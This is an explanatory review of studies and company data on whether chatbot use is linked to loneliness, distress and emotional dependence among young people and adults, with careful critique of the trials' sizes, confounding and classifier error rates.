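That may be good advice, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Twelve per cent of 1,340 people is about 160, so the group who relied on AI alone contained only about 50, or fewer if the 12% refers only to those with mental-health struggles. The two groups also differed before they used a chatbot. A girl whose parents dismissed her when she asked for help may end up with AI as her only support, and she may find it disappointing because her situation is worse, not because the chatbot helps her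 less than it helps others. A therapist may also make AI seem more helpful by correcting its mistakes or by helping a user feel better generally.

The fact that some young people rely only on AI also doesn't prove that it has replaced human support. If a boy would otherwise have told his aunt, ChatGPT has replaced a conversation with someone who could drive him to a clinic. But Surgo Health's respondents often described situations in which they would otherwise have told nobody, and then the relevant question is whether ChatGPT is better than silence. About one in three users said that AI did not prompt them to seek professional care. This is a reason to improve how chatbots refer people to help, but it doesn't mean that AI discouraged them from seeking it.

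### Three explanations for the link with distress

The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for emotional support, advice on problems or company, or when experiencing difficult emotions, were lonelier, had poorer mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past. Its July preview gave no figures for these differences. In a University of Bath study reported in Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026), students with the lowest wellbeing were also more likely to rely on chatbots.

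The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that, in the Ontario study, 57.7% of students who sought emotional support from AI met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. These rates imply that about 35% of all the students met the criteria, so "serious" here includes many children and does not mean a psychiatric diagnosis.

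One explanation is that distress leads young people to chatbots. If so, distress should precede AI use and be more closely tied to emotional uses than to homework. Several findings fit this explanation. Surgo Health's respondents gave loneliness and lack of help as their reasons for turning to AI. In Ontario, the link between emotional use and distress remained after the researchers accounted for academic use. Common Sense Media found that 45% of AI users who were often or sometimes lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, against 31% of those who were rarely or never lonely. Some of the suicidal thoughts that students reported to the Jed Foundation probably also predate their use of AI, though this can't be confirmed from the survey.

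The Ontario percentages imply that about 35% of students with serious emotional problems had sought support from AI, compared with 14% of the rest. Most of the distressed students had not, so distress alone is clearly not enough to make someone turn to AI for support.

Alternatively, chatbots may make distress worse, perhaps by displacing friends or, as Common Sense Media suggests, healthy ways of coping. If so, young people who start using them should get worse compared with equally unhappy peers who don't, and they should improve if they cut back. None of these surveys tests either prediction, because none reports following the same children over time. The four-week trial that assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT enrolled only adults. In Common Sense Media's June census, loneliness rose steadily with how often children used AI, with monthly users (44%) and weekly users (47%)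 falling between those who rarely or never used it and daily users. Frequent users were also less happy. This pattern would appear if more use did more harm, but also if lonelier children used AI more.

The Ontario figures put a rough limit on how much harm seeking emotional support from AI could have done there. If it caused the whole gap between users and non-users, then without it the overall rate of serious problems would have been about 29% instead of 35%. That difference would mean a great many children harmed, but even on this extreme assumption most of the distress has some other source.

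The remaining explanation is that some third factor, such as conflict at home, both upsets children and leads them to use chatbots. If so, the gap should shrink when researchers compare children in similar circumstances, and in Ontario it did. Serious emotional problems were nearly twice as common among students who sought support from AI, but only 26% more common after the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, academic AI use and whether students felt that they mattered to others.

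This is the most informative result of the three, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose a boy talks to a chatbot every evening, sees less of his friends, and becomes lonely, then depressed. Comparing him only with other lonely boys would hide the chatbot's role, so the adjustment may have removed some real harm from the estimate along with the confounding. The remaining 26% could also come from something the adjustment missed. All three explanations can be true of the same child. A girl might start confiding in an assistant because classmates bully her, then stop trying to make new friends because the assistant is easier company.

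To separate them, researchers would need to measure children's distress before they first seek support from AI, then compare those who later seek it with equally distressed children who don't. A school counsellor can use the link without knowing its cause. If a student mentions asking a chatbot for emotional support, the Ontario figures are reason enough to ask how she is doing. But a counsellor who waited for students to mention it would miss most of those in trouble, because most had never asked a chatbot for such help.

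## Do chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

Experiments and long-term studies offer some evidence that regular chatbot use makes adults slightly lonelier, and weaker evidence that it makes them dependent. In a large French trial, people who started having daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier than people who carried on as usual. In an American trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely. Smaller trials found no difference, and in other studies people felt less lonely straight after a chat. The youngest group studied was first-year university students, so the results may not hold for 13-year-olds, who are still learning how friendships work and can't easily find new company if they are unhappy at school.

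### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, of MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The trial had nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of talking to the chatbot and three kinds of conversation. The researchers measured participants' loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

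*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a revised version of the paper, reported no significant effect of a participant's group on these outcomes, meaning that any differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. But every group used ChatGPT, so comparing them can't show whether using ChatGPT at all affects these outcomes.

The trial could also have missed small differences between the versions. Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A difference of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past about four of them. As a rough rule, a comparison between two groups of n people each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4/√n SD. About 327 people used each mode, so the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting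 a difference of 0.22 SD. Adjusting for people's scores at the start makes it possible to detect smaller differences, but the trial could still have missed one of 0.05 or 0.1 SD.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. The associations were weak, with coefficients no larger than 0.06.

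This is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, because participants chose how long to talk. Suppose two women get the text version and start out equally lonely. One breaks up with her boyfriend in the second week, talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every night and ends the month lonelier. The other has an ordinary month and talks to it for five minutes a day. Heavier use would be correlated with growing loneliness, though the break-up caused both. Adjusting for initial loneliness wouldn't help, because the women started out the same. To test the effect of time spent talking, researchers would have to assign it randomly, say five minutes a day for some people and thirty for others.

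People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. This finding needs the same caution. Trust and attraction may lead to dependence, but they may also be part of what a dependence questionnaire measures.

### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four Western countries for a year. The study had 2,149 participants, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Participants chose how much to use chatbots, and Folk and Dunn examined whether changes in social chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness.

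In its simplest form, a lagged analysis of this kind fits two equations to the answers from successive surveys:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use + other factors

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness + other factors

The number b shows whether people who use chatbots more become lonelier than others who started out equally lonely. The number d shows whether lonelier people increase their use more than others who started with the same amount. If loneliness leads people to use chatbots but using them doesn't make people lonelier, d should be positive and b close to zero. More elaborate versions compare each person with their own average over the year, so that a lifelong tendency to be lonely can't produce the result.

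Folk and Dunn found that increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader, more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Both results could be right. Someone might feel more isolated while keeping the same friends, job and sense of belonging, and a stable measure may barely move in a few months whatever people do. But a single question is also more likely to produce a false effect. Suppose chatbot users are lonelier than other people all along, and an analysis compares a user with a non-user who both rated their loneliness 3 out of 10 in the first survey. The user is more likely than the non-user to have answered on an unusually good day, so her next rating will probably be higher even if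 nothing in her life has changed. Comparing people with their own average reduces this problem.

Something else in people's lives may also have changed between surveys. Folk and Dunn tracked major events such as a break-up or a move, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). That covers the most obvious changes, but a gradual one, such as a group of friends slowly ceasing to meet, would be harder to track. The researchers called their analyses exploratory and urged caution, but The Star wrote in its headline that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

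*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) took a similar approach to Reddit posts. The researchers matched people who used AI companions with others whose earlier characteristics made them about equally likely to do so, then compared how each group's writing changed. Companion users came to write more about other people and to express more emotion and grief, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching removes differences that were there from the beginning, but it can't rule out that a crisis led someone to try a companion and also changed what they wrote. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they find a forum where others do.

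### Chatbots against word games, diaries and strangers

A trial can avoid these problems if some participants don't get a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play New York Times word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants took screenshots at the start and end of each session, and Guingrich checked them all. The 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, which is very high for an online study.

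The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health, or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. But each group had fewer than 80 people by the end. By the rule of thumb, a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, so the result is decent evidence against a large effect of Replika but hardly any against a small one.

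The one difference was that Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week and after two. They averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against about 1.5 for those who played word games. By the third week the gap was no longer significant. A temporary wish for company could be good for people if it leads them to see friends. It could also mean that the chatbot reminded them of something they lacked.

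People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores didn't change to match. Users' accounts, positive or negative, may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot affects their social lives.

Guingrich and Graziano summarise a five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues at Microsoft. The researchers encouraged 89 participants to talk to Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT about social and emotional matters for at least 10 minutes a day, and asked the other 60 to use the internet and AI as they normally would. The chatbot group reported liking time with other people, and liked it more as the study went on. This is mildly reassuring about whether chatbots replace human contact, although people who enjoy company more may not seek it out more.

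For two weeks, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had some first-year students text a randomly chosen fellow student, others text a chatbot named Sam, and others write a sentence a day about their lives. Nearly 300 students took part, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). Li's team designed Sam to behave like an ideal supportive friend, as Metko explains in the newsletter BrainPost. All three groups wrote on the messaging platform Discord.

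Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

A simpler explanation is that the students with a human partner had made a friend. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that a third of them exchanged contact details to stay in touch. The pairs had also met briefly in person before they began texting, so the trial compared a chatbot with a new acquaintance rather than with an anonymous texting partner. That may be the relevant comparison for a student deciding how to spend a lonely evening.

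UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students who texted the chatbot Sam did not become lonelier than those who kept a diary, and the researchers warn against reading the trial as evidence of harm. Most students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for any of the activities to help. Dunn thinks a chatbot companion could be more useful to isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

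### Taking up daily chats, and giving up AI

The largest trial found that having personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, an article for Fortune, puts the number of participants at 12,365. Those who took up the conversations also became less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, ate dinner alone more often, and spent less time with friends and family.

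Osmonbekov also wrote that participants thought the conversations went better than they would have gone with a human. The trial can't support that, because it had no group that talked to people instead.

The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out opposing predictions. Talking things over with AI might help people make sense of their worries or keep them dwelling on their problems, and it might give them the confidence to see others or take the place of seeing them. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in each case. The number of dinners people ate alone is especially useful evidence, because people can count dinners more reliably than they can rate their loneliness, and a participant who wanted to please the researchers would probably not think to invent solitary dinners.

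The trial was big enough to detect effects that few people would notice in themselves. The researchers planned for 4,000 people in each group at the end, which would let them detect a difference of about 0.06 SD. However, they compared everyone they had asked to talk to AI with everyone they hadn't, whether or not they complied. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the effect if some participants gave up after three days. Participants reported their own compliance, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

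AI may not be the whole cause, since spending a few minutes every day on worries might make people feel worse even if they only wrote them down. In a four-week British trial of 2,028 adults, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday, some about emotional and personal matters and others about British policy debates. Those who talked about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. Both groups used AI, so the topic must have made the difference. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations were not harmful in themselves but took up time that would have been better spent on a livelier subject. They base this on a non-randomized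 comparison with people who had talked to the AI only once.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away from people, the reverse of the French trial. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and they worked about as many hours as before. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

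Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. More than four in five said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations involved relationships or personal reflection. Dwelling on problems is therefore an unlikely explanation for their loneliness. A better explanation is that ChatGPT displaced contact with other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, and the two may end up having lunch. In written answers, 7.7% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described turning to people for help or conversation that they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% reported better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change.

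Some of the improvement may not have been specific to giving up AI. In 9.2% of the answers, people mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and giving up YouTube might have had the same effect. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see friends. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a day without AI partly to reduce differences in expectation between the groups. The volunteers had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed the people who would find giving it up hardest.

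Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the people who had given it up for two weeks were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 SD. That is a surprisingly lasting effect for so short a break, but only 442 people were still answering the surveys. About 76% of those who had given up AI replied, compared with 66% of the others. If the more contented people in the comparison group were the ones who stopped answering, the gap would look larger than it was.

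Zhao and colleagues also found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer, in months or years, benefited more from the break, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. These results are more consistent with the idea that AI gradually takes over small tasks that used to involve other people, so that even moderate users can lose contact with others. They count against the simpler idea that every extra hour of use makes people lonelier.

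### Do people become dependent?

Loneliness and dependence don't always occur together. A man might feel no lonelier than last year and still panic when his chatbot is down. The trials contain less evidence about dependence than about loneliness, partly because researchers can't ethically try to make people dependent and partly because few people develop a serious problem in a month.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that many people come to rely on AI for comfort without meaning to. For example, a worker who asks for help with a tense email may also complain about her boss, get a kind reply and go to the chatbot first next time. The Australian children in eSafety's survey similarly said they had begun to discuss personal things with ChatGPT only after using it a few times.

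The main evidence in the paper comes from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Before and after the 28 days, that trial's participants had said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. Shi and colleagues report these changes:

| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
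| Non-personal | little change | little change |

These are changes within each group. All three groups were studied over the same month, so the contrast with the non-personal group suggests that the topic mattered. But the paper reports no test of whether the groups differed from one another by more than chance, though one would be easy to run on the existing data.

Even if the shift is real, it may not be dependence. People who had never confided in a chatbot had just spent a month doing so, and many may have found it better than they expected. The study measured stated preferences, not whom people later talked to, though the researchers describe the results as evidence that AI redirects people's choices. In the original analysis, the kind of conversation had no significant effect on emotional dependence or on contact with real people. The change in preference may be an early sign of a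 change in behaviour that takes more than a month to appear, or it may never lead to one.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern seen in addiction, in which people keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. Each week, they asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the AI. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and described this as a signal that dependence was forming.

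That figure should not be read as a rate of dependence. Sorting people by whether two ratings rose or fell creates four groups, and each would contain about a quarter of the people if the ratings only drifted at random. Comparing people whom the researchers assigned to different conversations gives better evidence. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics made the pattern somewhat more common, with about one additional case for every 23 people. It also raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. But the measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and a conversation about British policy gives people much less to act on.

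Other trials found little sign of a habit. In the Microsoft study, people who talked to a chatbot every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano followed up with participants four weeks after the Replika trial ended. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 62% had continued to play the word games after the trial, and only 22% had continued to chat with Replika. By the time of the follow-up, 26 were still playing and six were still using Replika. In the UBC trial, students with a chatbot were also less likely to continue than those with a human partner.

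Wordle is a demanding comparison, and most people who play it every morning are not dependent on it. The trial shows that Replika is not irresistible to the average adult who is paid to try it, but it can't show what happens to people who seek out a companion because they are unhappy, who are the most likely to become dependent. If one user in a hundred developed a serious problem, a trial with 78 people in the chatbot group would often include no such person.

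### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that chatbots help with loneliness comes from studies that measure loneliness right after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Journal of Consumer Research, 2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

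The conversations lasted 15 minutes, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication. A deliberately useless chatbot had no effect, so people did not feel better merely because they had typed for a while. In another experiment, participants talked to an AI companion every day for a week and continued to feel less lonely after using it. The paper accurately calls these effects "momentary reductions", since someone can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be as lonely as before the next morning.

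Other trials also found only temporary relief. Chatting with Sam improved the UBC students' mood but didn't reduce their loneliness two weeks later. In the British trial, the warmer versions of the AI improved people's mood slightly more than the colder ones, but the improvement shrank over the month, and by the end neither kind had done more for people's emotional or social health.

The one encouraging report of a longer effect comes from a pilot programme in New York, mentioned by Osmonbekov, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. A decline on its own is weak evidence, because people often join such programmes when they are loneliest and would have improved somewhat anyway. But older people who live alone could plausibly benefit, and none of the larger trials concentrated on them.

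### The studies compared

The table gives effects in standard deviations where possible. For the Replika and French trials, it gives the smallest difference that each could reliably detect given its size.

| Study | Participants and length | Comparison | Main result | Funding or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Different versions of ChatGPT and topics | No significant effect of version or topic | Four of eleven researchers worked at OpenAI |
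| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults, 12 months | None (repeated surveys) | More use predicted more emotional isolation, but not less social connection | University researchers |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Word games | No significant effect on loneliness (detectable: about 0.45 SD) | Princeton University and the US National Science Foundation |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 people, 5 weeks | Usual use of AI and the internet | More attachment, but not more dependency | Microsoft researchers |
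| Li, Dunn and colleagues | Nearly 300 students, 2 weeks | A fellow student or a diary | Only texting a student reduced loneliness | University researchers |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 28 days | Usual behaviour | More loneliness and more dinners alone (detectable: about 0.06 SD) | No sponsor in the trial's public registration |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Giving up AI for one day | Giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD | University researchers |
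| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Emotional or political conversations | Emotional health 0.06 SD worse after emotional conversations | Some researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Daily chats for 1 week | Before and after each chat | Less loneliness straight after a chat | No conflicts of interest declared |

The trials without a significant effect don't contradict the French and American ones. Most were too small to detect a change of 0.1 SD, and the MIT and OpenAI trial had no group without a chatbot. The French and American trials are more convincing together than alone, because one added AI and the other removed it, and both found more loneliness and less time with other people in the group with more AI use. They tested somewhat different uses, though, since the French participants talked about their personal lives and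 the Americans mostly used AI for work.

### How a chat can help while the habit hurts

A chatbot could relieve loneliness every evening and still increase it over a month. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 when she gets home, and half an hour with a companion chatbot brings it down to 4. Because she feels better, she doesn't phone her sister, and after some weeks her sister phones less often too. By the end of the month, her loneliness is 7 when she gets home, and the chatbot brings it down to 5. Measuring her loneliness before and after each chat would correctly show a two-point drop every time, while surveying her as she got home at the start and end of the month would correctly show a one-point rise.

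The idea depends on loneliness being useful. Like hunger, it is unpleasant, and it pushes people to look for company. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, a researcher named Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" that brings some relief without providing what people need. This explanation predicts the extra dinners people ate alone in the French trial. The Replika trial fits it less well, since for the first two weeks its users wanted company more than the word-game players did. None of these trials has followed the same people through the whole sequence, from feeling relief after a chat, to not making a phone call, to becoming lonelier.

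The balance probably also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A student living in a hall with other first-years gives up a real chance of friendship if she spends her evenings with Sam. A housebound widower whose friends have died may give up only television, and an hour of relief could be worth having even if it doesn't make him less lonely in the long run.

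## What do AI companies' own records show?

Emotional conversations are a small share of ChatGPT and Claude use, and on ChatGPT, at least, a small group of users has a disproportionate number of them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Company records cover enough people to measure a problem this rare, but software identifies these users, and a modest change in its settings can double or halve the total.

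### How companies label conversations

Companies can't have staff read millions of private chats, so they use a language model to label them. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI built 25 classifiers. Each one prompts a model with a question about a conversation, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions, and the model answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and remarks about self-worth. The other 20 check for more specific cues and run only on conversations that a related broad classifier has flagged. This saves a lot of computing, but if the broad classifiers miss a conversation, the specific ones never run on it.

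The software then calculates what share of each person's conversations contained each cue. It stores the labels under an internal user number and discards the text, so researchers can follow a person over time, or compare the labels with survey answers, without reading the chats. Anthropic uses a tool, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), that labels conversations, groups similar ones and has a model summarise each group. The quotations in these summaries are illustrative, not word for word, so they are only a rough guide to what people typed.

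Many of the cues are ambiguous. OpenAI's classifier for distress when ChatGPT is unavailable also covers frustration when ChatGPT is slow or doesn't do what the user wants, so a programmer who swears at a late reply could trigger it without being attached to the assistant. One example for the affectionate language classifier is "Thank you for being here", which some people would type out of politeness.

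Long conversations are also more likely to be mislabelled. When Phang and colleagues labelled conversations from the MIT and OpenAI trial, they flagged a whole conversation if any one message in it was flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, a conversation of 10 messages has a 1% chance of a false label, and one of 200 messages has an 18% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so false labels alone would make them look more emotional than other users.

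To correct for this, Phang and colleagues calculated how often a random sample of K messages from a conversation would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation with N messages, m of them flagged, the adjusted score is:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that the sample contains no flagged message. After the adjustment, the heaviest users scored somewhat lower but still showed more emotional cues than other users. For ordinary ChatGPT users outside the trial, the model classified each conversation as a whole, so errors on separate messages did not add up.

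### Who has emotional conversations?

Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with ChatGPT. They classed people as heavy users if, on any one day, those people were among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages. The researchers followed heavy users from that day on and compared them with randomly chosen voice users.

Published figures for the study's size vary. The paper's text gives more than 3 million conversations, while the abstract of OpenAI's own copy gives more than 4 million. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives nearly 40 million "interactions". That figure is probably close to the number of labels, since the classifiers made about 36 million separate judgements.

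Even most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users, who mostly spoke English, triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users for each classifier, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign of emotional use and an even poorer sign of dependence.

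This concentration also makes platform averages misleading. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations, but only 1% of users have emotional ones, and they have them half the time. Only 0.5% of all conversations would be emotional, which looks negligible, but they would be a large part of those users' experience.

In a separate set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. This may be because people who want an emotional conversation are more likely to choose voice. When the MIT and OpenAI trial assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more of these cues.

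OpenAI also received 4,076 responses to a survey, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but the two groups gave broadly similar answers. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people, because the others didn't have enough conversations in English. Within this smaller group, people who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations, which is decent evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But people can call a chatbot a friend and still manage well without it. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, while the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so the survey missed people who never used the website.

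Among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less common over time, but they increased in a small group. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI began following people after an unusually busy day, and some of them would have calmed down whatever ChatGPT did.

Anthropic found a similarly low rate of emotional use. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as "affective", a category that included coaching and relationship advice as well as companionship. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The researchers sensibly left out requests to write stories, since a fictional character's loneliness isn't evidence that the user is lonely.

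Users' language became slightly more positive during these conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be an artefact, because people often open with a problem and then discuss it more neutrally. It did not follow individual users and had not yet studied whether such conversations lead to emotional dependence.

### From a small percentage to a number of people

Irina Raicu noted in an article for Santa Clara University that OpenAI's chief executive had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million shortly before the October 2025 estimate. At a rate of 0.15%, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The same rate would give about 1.35 million people, but the rate may have changed, partly because OpenAI had altered how ChatGPT responds to such users. OpenAI also warned that its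 later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

OpenAI looked for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to dependence. But the 0.15% covers people who showed "potentially heightened" attachment, not people assessed by a clinician. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* added the three figures to get nearly three million people. OpenAI says the groups overlap, so the number of different people could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

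A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. The same 1.2 million people might show signs of it every week, which would suggest a lasting problem. Or most might show signs for only a week or two after a break-up, in which case many more people would be affected over a year, but less seriously.

The largest uncertainty is how often the classifier is wrong. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The published share depends on three numbers:

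share flagged = (true share × proportion of true cases caught) + (share of everyone else × proportion wrongly flagged)

Suppose 0.1% of 800 million users, or 800,000 people, are dependent. The table shows what a company would report at three settings of a hypothetical classifier.

| Setting | Dependent users flagged | Other users flagged | Total flagged | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.02% | 480,000 | about 160,000 | about 640,000 | 0.08% |
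| Medium: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.07% | 640,000 | about 560,000 | about 1.2 million | 0.15% |
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 720,000 | about 1.6 million | about 2.3 million | 0.29% |

The number of dependent people is the same in every row, but the reported share more than triples. At the medium setting, which happens to match OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, nearly half the people flagged are not dependent, and at the loose setting more than two-thirds are not. A reader who knew both error rates could calculate the true share from OpenAI's figure, but the company's announcement gives neither.

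Anthropic's data show how much the threshold matters. Sharma and colleagues rated reliance on Claude on the four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The table uses the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study and the paper's count of moderate and severe cases.

| What counts as reliance | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe only | about 1 in 2,500 | about 600 |
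| Moderate or severe | about 1 in 390 | 3,850 |
| Mild, moderate or severe | about 1 in 110 | about 14,000 |

A journalist could accurately report the lowest figure or one 23 times as high. The middle row is probably the most useful for measuring dependence, because it counts only people who at least have difficulty functioning without the chatbot, while "mild" includes habitual checking.

The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level except when the human rating was "severe".

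Anthropic's figure of 1 in 390, or 0.26%, is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of people, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose 999 users have five conversations a week each and one dependent user has 50. The dependent user is only 0.1% of the users but accounts for about 1% of the conversations. Anthropic's higher figure is therefore no evidence that Claude's users are more dependent.

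### Letting Claude decide

Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal choices. Severe cases were rare. Users systematically left moral judgements to Claude in about one conversation in 2,100, and handed over many decisions across different parts of their lives in about one in 6,000. A moderate tendency to let Claude decide what to do was more common, appearing in about one conversation in 113.

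The researchers found a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, judgements or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Because software accounted for about 40% of use, the average across all conversations understates the risk for people asking about their relationships.

Claude rarely pushed people into this. They asked it what to do, requested complete messages to send to partners or relatives, and usually accepted what it gave them. That isn't always harmful. A shy man may be glad he sent a kind apology that Claude wrote, and the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a user's choice matched his values. They found stronger evidence of harm in about 270 conversations (0.018%), where people had acted on Claude's suggestions and showed signs, often regret, that this went against their values. In about another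 720 (0.048%), people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them.

These risks appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. The risks became more common even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. For example, as models improve, fewer users may send complaints about simple mistakes, and troubling conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

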